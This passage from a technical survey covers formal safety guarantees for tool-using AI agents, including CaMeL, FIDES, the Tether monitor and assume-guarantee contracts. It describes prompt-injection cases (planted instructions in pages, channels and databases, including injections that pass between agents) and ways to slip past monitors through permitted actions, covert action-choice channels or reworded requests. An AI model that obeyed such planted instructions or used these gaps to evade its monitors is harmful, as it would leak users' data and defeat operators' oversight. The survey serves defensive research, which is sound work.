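The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks questions at random moments, and also whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a regret of order

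T^(−1/(2n+1))

apart from logarithms and constants, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

With one dimension and a million steps, these expressions give a regret of 1%, with the agent asking questions at 10% of the steps. With ten dimensions, the figures rise to 52% and 72%. The constants could change them a lot, but the trend is discouraging for an agent that reads text, since a useful description of a web page may need hundreds of dimensions.

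Local generalization is also doubtful when an attacker chooses the inputs. Two invoices can differ by one digit in the account number, with one safe to pay and the other fraudulent. The theorem would then need either a huge L or a measure of distance that puts the two invoices far apart, and somebody would have to find that measure without knowing what the attacker will try next. An attacker who writes a web page can choose its exact text, which breaks the smoothness condition, so the agent has to rely on finite Littlestone dimension. Even the class of rules of the form "act if the score exceeds some cut-off", where the score can be any number from 0 to 1, has infinite Littlestone dimension.

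The 2025 follow-up paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster, in environments where some actions are irreversible. It defines regret as how much less total reward the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that erased everything early on would lose reward at every later step, so an agent that often makes such errors can't achieve low regret. The method again requires a mentor who is available and competent. If the mentor would approve a convincing fraudulent invoice, the agent could pay it too without violating the theorem's guarantee.

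### Hypotheses that describe only part of a tool

Realizability is hardest to defend when a tool's owner is studying the agent. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. At least one player then faces an opponent outside its hypotheses. Finding a general and natural class that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem, and it remains open.

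Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel and discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021), allows hypotheses that describe the environment only partially. A hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real distribution always lies in the set. For example, the hypothesis "each call does harm with probability at most 5%, whatever has happened before" can be true of a tool too complicated for the agent to model. In a robust MDP the analyst supplies such sets, but an infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which ones are correct.

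*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the benefit with a bet. An opponent has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks the player one of them. The player wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian player who treats the choice of question as unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But if the opponent knows the answers and can predict the player's guesses, it will ask a question the player would get wrong, if there is one. The player then wins only when both guesses are right, which happens a quarter of the time, and loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet. An infra-Bayesian player whose hypothesis allows any rule for choosing the question declines the bet because its worst-case expected gain is negative.

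The article also argues that an agent can't include hypotheses more complex than itself. A reader objects that an agent may not need to simulate a tool to identify it. For example, two functions on networks can both be very hard to compute in general, yet testing a tool on a single well-chosen network can show which one it uses. A respondent accepts this but considers such cases contrived, and doubts that any class of hypotheses an agent could feasibly learn would contain an exact description of the real world.

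Kosoy proved the first regret bounds for choices of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Let V\* be the best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not what the tool would do within it. Over T rounds, the regret is

R_T = T·V\* − (expected total reward)

Suppose an agent can use either of two search services. Under one hypothesis, service A is right at least 90% of the time and service B at least 60%, and under the other, the figures are reversed. Within these limits, the services can react to everything the agent has done. If either hypothesis is true, V\* is 0.9. A regret of √T would then guarantee at least 8,900 correct answers in 10,000 rounds on average, although the agent never learns how either service works.

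Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to tasks with several steps. For H steps per task, S states and A actions, the regret over T tasks is of order

H · √(S³·A·T)

apart from logarithms. With 100 states and 10 actions, it takes more than ten million tasks before this is smaller than the largest possible loss. The method isn't computationally efficient, either. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case, in which linear equations connect each action to the average outcome and rewards are also linear. They also proved that several small generalizations are NP-hard.

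The first working agent of this type appeared in May 2026. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report that it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners. It handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state, so it could not yet run an agent loop.

This approach weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because at least one hypothesis still has to be true. The hypothesis that anything can happen is true of every tool, but it gives no guarantee. A useful guarantee needs a narrower hypothesis, such as the 5% limit on harm, which an attacker may be able to violate.

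The guarantees also concern regret, so they allow mistakes, and the results for longer tasks assume a fresh start each time. The way the learner explores can increase the risk. In a simple version of the algorithm by Kosoy and Pathak, the learner assumes the best about actions it knows little about, and if its current estimates allow no outcome for some action, it tries that action to learn more. This rule can lead the agent to run a command because it is unfamiliar, even if the command might erase a database.

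## Guarantees that hold whatever a tool returns

An operator who can't predict what a tool will return may still be able to keep the output from affecting the chance of a particular failure. The web-reading agent leaks its file more often when a page is hostile because the language model that reads the page also decides whether to send the file. If a designer gives these jobs to separate components and keeps the page's text away from the one that can send files, hostile pages no longer raise the chance of a leak.

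### Non-interference

Call a tool call "protected" if it could cause the failure in question, such as a call that sends a file. Let A be the record of all protected calls in a run, including their order and the data they carry. Tool output is untrusted if an attacker may have written it. An agent satisfies non-interference, a notion that goes back to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982, if untrusted output has no effect on the probability of any record. For any two schedulers σ and σ′ that differ only in untrusted output, and for every possible record a,

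Pr(A = a; σ) = Pr(A = a; σ′)

To prove this for a design, we compare two runs with the same user request and random draws but different pages. The component that makes protected calls starts with the same inputs in both runs, so it makes the same first call. If the pages can't alter what trusted tools return, or influence when or how often this component runs, then each reply is the same in both runs, and so is the call that follows it. The two records therefore match for every set of random draws, so each record has the same probability under both schedulers.

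The record shows whether the file leaked, so the leak probability is the sum of Pr(A = a; σ) over all records that contain a leak. That sum is the same for every scheduler, so Pmax = Pmin.

The probability may still be too high. If the sending component sends the file by mistake with probability 0.001 in each iteration, the risk over 20 iterations is 2.0%. That risk is the same whichever pages arrive, whereas hostile pages could raise it to 64.2% in the original design. Non-interference also means that the upper limit of 0.30% from 1,000 clean runs with ordinary pages holds against an attacker who writes new pages, as long as users' requests stay like those in the test.

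### CaMeL: a plan that tools cannot rewrite

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies this idea to agents that use tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and extends it. A privileged language model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined language model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

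Suppose a user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at 3pm, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. The plan has three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to extract Bob's address from them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

The separation protects the choice of tools in this plan, but not the data passed to those tools. A hostile instruction in the channel to delete an archive has no effect, because the plan contains no such call and the privileged model never receives the message. But a message with a false address for Bob can redirect the text to a stranger.

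CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each call, a policy written as a Python function checks these tags and allows or refuses the call. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would block both the redirected message and the legitimate one, because the address comes from the channel in both cases.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new one. This is weaker than non-interference, but it still gives a bound. Let B be the event that the privileged model writes a plan that some combination of tool outputs could turn into a failure, despite the policies. A failure requires such a plan, so

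Pr(U; σ) ≤ Pr(B) for every scheduler σ

The privileged model writes the plan before any tool returns anything, so no tool output can change Pr(B).

CaMeLoT checks for some of these plans automatically. It converts each plan into a finite-state machine, leaving open which branches run and how often loops repeat. A model checker then looks for any path that breaks a rule, such as a path that disconnects a computer from the network without the incident-response team's approval. If it finds one, the privileged model gets the path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. The check happens before any tool runs and covers every branch a tool could select. It also rejects some safe plans, because the finite-state machine can contain rule-breaking paths that can't occur when the plan runs.

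### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Control-flow integrity can fail when CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent calls a database agent and a notification agent, all three protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

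The plans of the coordinator and the database agent didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats requests from the coordinator as trusted, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, any system of this type with several agents and at least one untrusted tool lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if every agent has it individually.

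Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the values never reach the receiving agent's privileged model. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and the applicant example shows that an attacker who targets the gap between agents can succeed more often.

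### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. For example, if Ann and Bea may read one document and Bea and Cal may read another, only Bea may read a summary of both.

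Suppose the user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The agent fetches the emails. They are untrusted, so FIDES stores their text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a separate model without tools whether the emails contain a meeting request. The only possible answers are yes and no.
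3. The planning model reads the answer. If it is yes, the separate model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The planning model requests a calendar event with those details, and FIDES checks the labels against a policy before making the call.

A strict policy would refuse the last call, because the decision to make it depended on an answer derived from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer, because such an answer cannot contain an instruction. An attacker who controls one such answer can put the planning model in only two situations. If the model chooses harmful calls with probability p_yes after a yes and p_no after a no, the worst-case probability is the larger of the two, and an operator can test both situations. Ten such answers allow 1,024 combinations. The attacker can still choose the details of the event.

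FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy for confidential data, which means that for any fixed sequence of steps, the publicly visible effects must be the same whatever the confidential data contain. Confidential data can still influence which sequence the agent follows. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive because it would essentially rule out any publicly visible call after the agent had used a tool that may read confidential data.

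Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. The basic agent in the table puts all tool output directly into its context. Both agents use GPT-4o, and the attack counts exclude cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. The other columns give the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
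|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack for both agents, and the main benefit of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under those checks. However, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real operator has to choose the labels without knowing where the attacks will come from.

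One banking task shows how a label can be wrong. The user wanted a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions but labelled the amounts as trusted, even though anyone who can send money to the account can choose an amount. The agent changed the password because one amount was large.

### What separation costs

The main objection to strict separation is that it makes agents much less useful, and the GPT-4o results support this. Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent without a policy completed 84.3% of tasks, while FIDES with a policy completed 50.0%.

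Some of the loss comes from the language model's mistakes, such as confusing variable names, and better models make fewer of them. In the travel tasks, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 raised completion under the policy from 41% to 68%. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five newer models and found that the loss from using multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest.

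A better model can't remove the rest of the loss. In 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, the right calls depend on what the tools return. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, and an agent that follows a genuine file may also follow a forged one. A policy that can't tell the two apart has to block both to stop the forgery.

Separation can also slow an agent down. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt, because its plans are longer than ordinary tool requests. An operator whose agent handles only low-value tasks may reasonably prefer a faster defence with a low measured attack rate, although that rate doesn't limit what a new attack could achieve.

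### Tether: proofs about a policy

If a reference monitor blocks every call that would complete a failure, the probability of that failure is zero under every scheduler. This does not require non-interference, so tool output may influence everything else the agent does. The proof must show that the policy leaves no way around the block and that the monitor correctly identifies what each call does.

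Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor, *Tether*, for agents that run commands on a computer. Unlike the probabilistic monitor that Solko-Breslin developed with other colleagues, Tether doesn't need a predefined rule for what each command does. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and observes which files the command reads and writes. If the policy allows the observed actions, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

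Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential server list over the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical. Tether allows the first but blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the server list's "sensitive" label.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean 4, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. They proved that seven properties hold for action sequences of any length. For example, data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network, and the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive, secret or untrusted data.

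These proofs concern a model with 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload". Sistla and colleagues tested the software that translates real commands into these actions, but did not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each operation in one of the many ways Linux allows, and compared Tether's decision with the correct one. They also had a language model try to get past the monitor. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the gaps it found. An early version, for example, failed to track hard links, which give one file several names.

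The main tests used recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 344 cases cover only attacks in which Tether could observe and model every action, which leaves out attacks through databases and background programs. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark recordings, so Tether might do worse on new tasks. Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate can be a burden, because if one run in 1,000 is an attack, about 98% of the runs that Tether blocks will be harmless.

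### Provers for permission rules

Other companies offer proofs about the rules alone. NVIDIA's policy prover for OpenShell, its system for running agents in restricted environments, checks whether the permissions in a model of the policy stay within the operator's limits. According to the guide *Policy Prover*, the program translates the policy into logical constraints and searches for values that would allow something dangerous. It can reveal, for example, that a writable folder overrides a rule that makes the whole disk read-only.

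Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar program that checks whether a rewritten rule is equivalent to the original. In its example, an agent simplifies a rule that opens two network ports only in production, and a misplaced condition can leave one port open everywhere.

A proof of this kind covers every request the agent could make, so it holds whatever a tool's output leads the agent to try. But it shows only what the rules permit. In OpenShell, a separate supervisor applies the rules to each outgoing request, and a fault in the supervisor could let through a request that the rules forbid. Sistla and colleagues also point out that OpenShell's rules don't take earlier actions into account, so a rule that allows the agent to upload the report would still allow the upload after the agent had copied the server list into the report.

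### Assume-guarantee contracts

Many safeguards can offer only probabilistic guarantees. An assume-guarantee contract states that a component will do its job with at least a given probability if its inputs meet a stated condition. If each component's guarantee supplies the condition that the next one needs, an analyst can combine the probabilities into a bound for the whole system.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three such layers and illustrates them with a care-home robot. A caregiver asks the robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

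- **The user layer** checks the plan against the request and the home's rules. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours, for example.
- **The operational layer** checks whether current conditions are ones that the robot is certified for. It cancels the visit to room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- **The functional layer** controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

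Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the three layers keep their promises. Without any knowledge of how their failures are related,

Pr(safe) ≥ max(0, p_U + p_O + p_F − 2)

This is the union bound applied to the three failure probabilities. If the analyst knows how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have, the probability is exactly

Pr(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative figures, not measurements from a robot. With p_U = 0.95, p_O = 0.90 and p_F = 0.92, the first formula gives a success probability of at least 77.0%, so the robot fails with probability at most 23.0%. With the same p_U, p_O|U = 0.94 and p_F|OU = 0.96, the second formula gives a success probability of 85.7%, or a 14.3% probability of failure.

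The paper also wrongly presents 83.0% as a lower limit on safety. It gets this figure by adding to the 77.0% the chance that each pair of layers fails together, set at 2% for all three pairs. The result is an upper limit, and the paper's own exact calculation from these figures gives 82.6%. Adding the chances for only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower limit of 81.0%. The example's inputs are also inconsistent, since the two exact formulas give 82.6% and 85.7%. The conditional figures imply that the user and operational layers fail together 4.3% of the time, not 2%.

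To cover hostile tools, each factor in the product must be the lowest probability that any scheduler could force, given everything that has happened so far. Bensalem and colleagues cite a study in which language models failed to detect 12.24% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 70.72% when the requests were reworded to deceive them. If the operational layer failed at the higher rate, the probability of safety would fall from 85.7% to 26.7%. Bensalem and colleagues assume a purpose-built checker that would do better, but its guarantee would also need testing against attackers.

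### Failures outside the guarantees

An attacker can do harm using only actions the policy permits. In FIDES, a hostile email can make the separate model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. A coding agent can add a security flaw to a file it is supposed to edit, with the same pattern of reads and writes as an honest change. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other would require a monitor that understands the content. An operator can limit the number of such actions, as Wu and colleagues do with their action budget, but even one may cause unacceptable harm.

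The policy can be wrong. If nobody labels the server list as sensitive, the agent can still upload it, even though every proof about Tether's policy remains correct. Good policies also take time to write. According to Sistla and colleagues, practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

Errors in the monitor matter more when someone is looking for them. For a failure that the policy rules out,

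Pr(failure) ≤ Pr(the monitor misses or misreads an action)

As with the redaction tool, a low error rate on ordinary inputs doesn't limit this probability when an attacker chooses the commands. Tether's guarantee also depends on the operating system, the network proxy and the program that records system calls.

Finally, an agent can reveal information through its choice of actions. Suppose an agent reads a confidential diagnosis and then sends one of 1,024 public leaflets to an outside printing service. Each leaflet is public, so a check on the data's labels allows the call, but the choice of leaflet can reveal up to ten bits about the diagnosis. To prevent this, the agent would have to send the same leaflet whatever the diagnosis. The timing of requests and the size of network packets can reveal more, and Costa and colleagues exclude both from their model.
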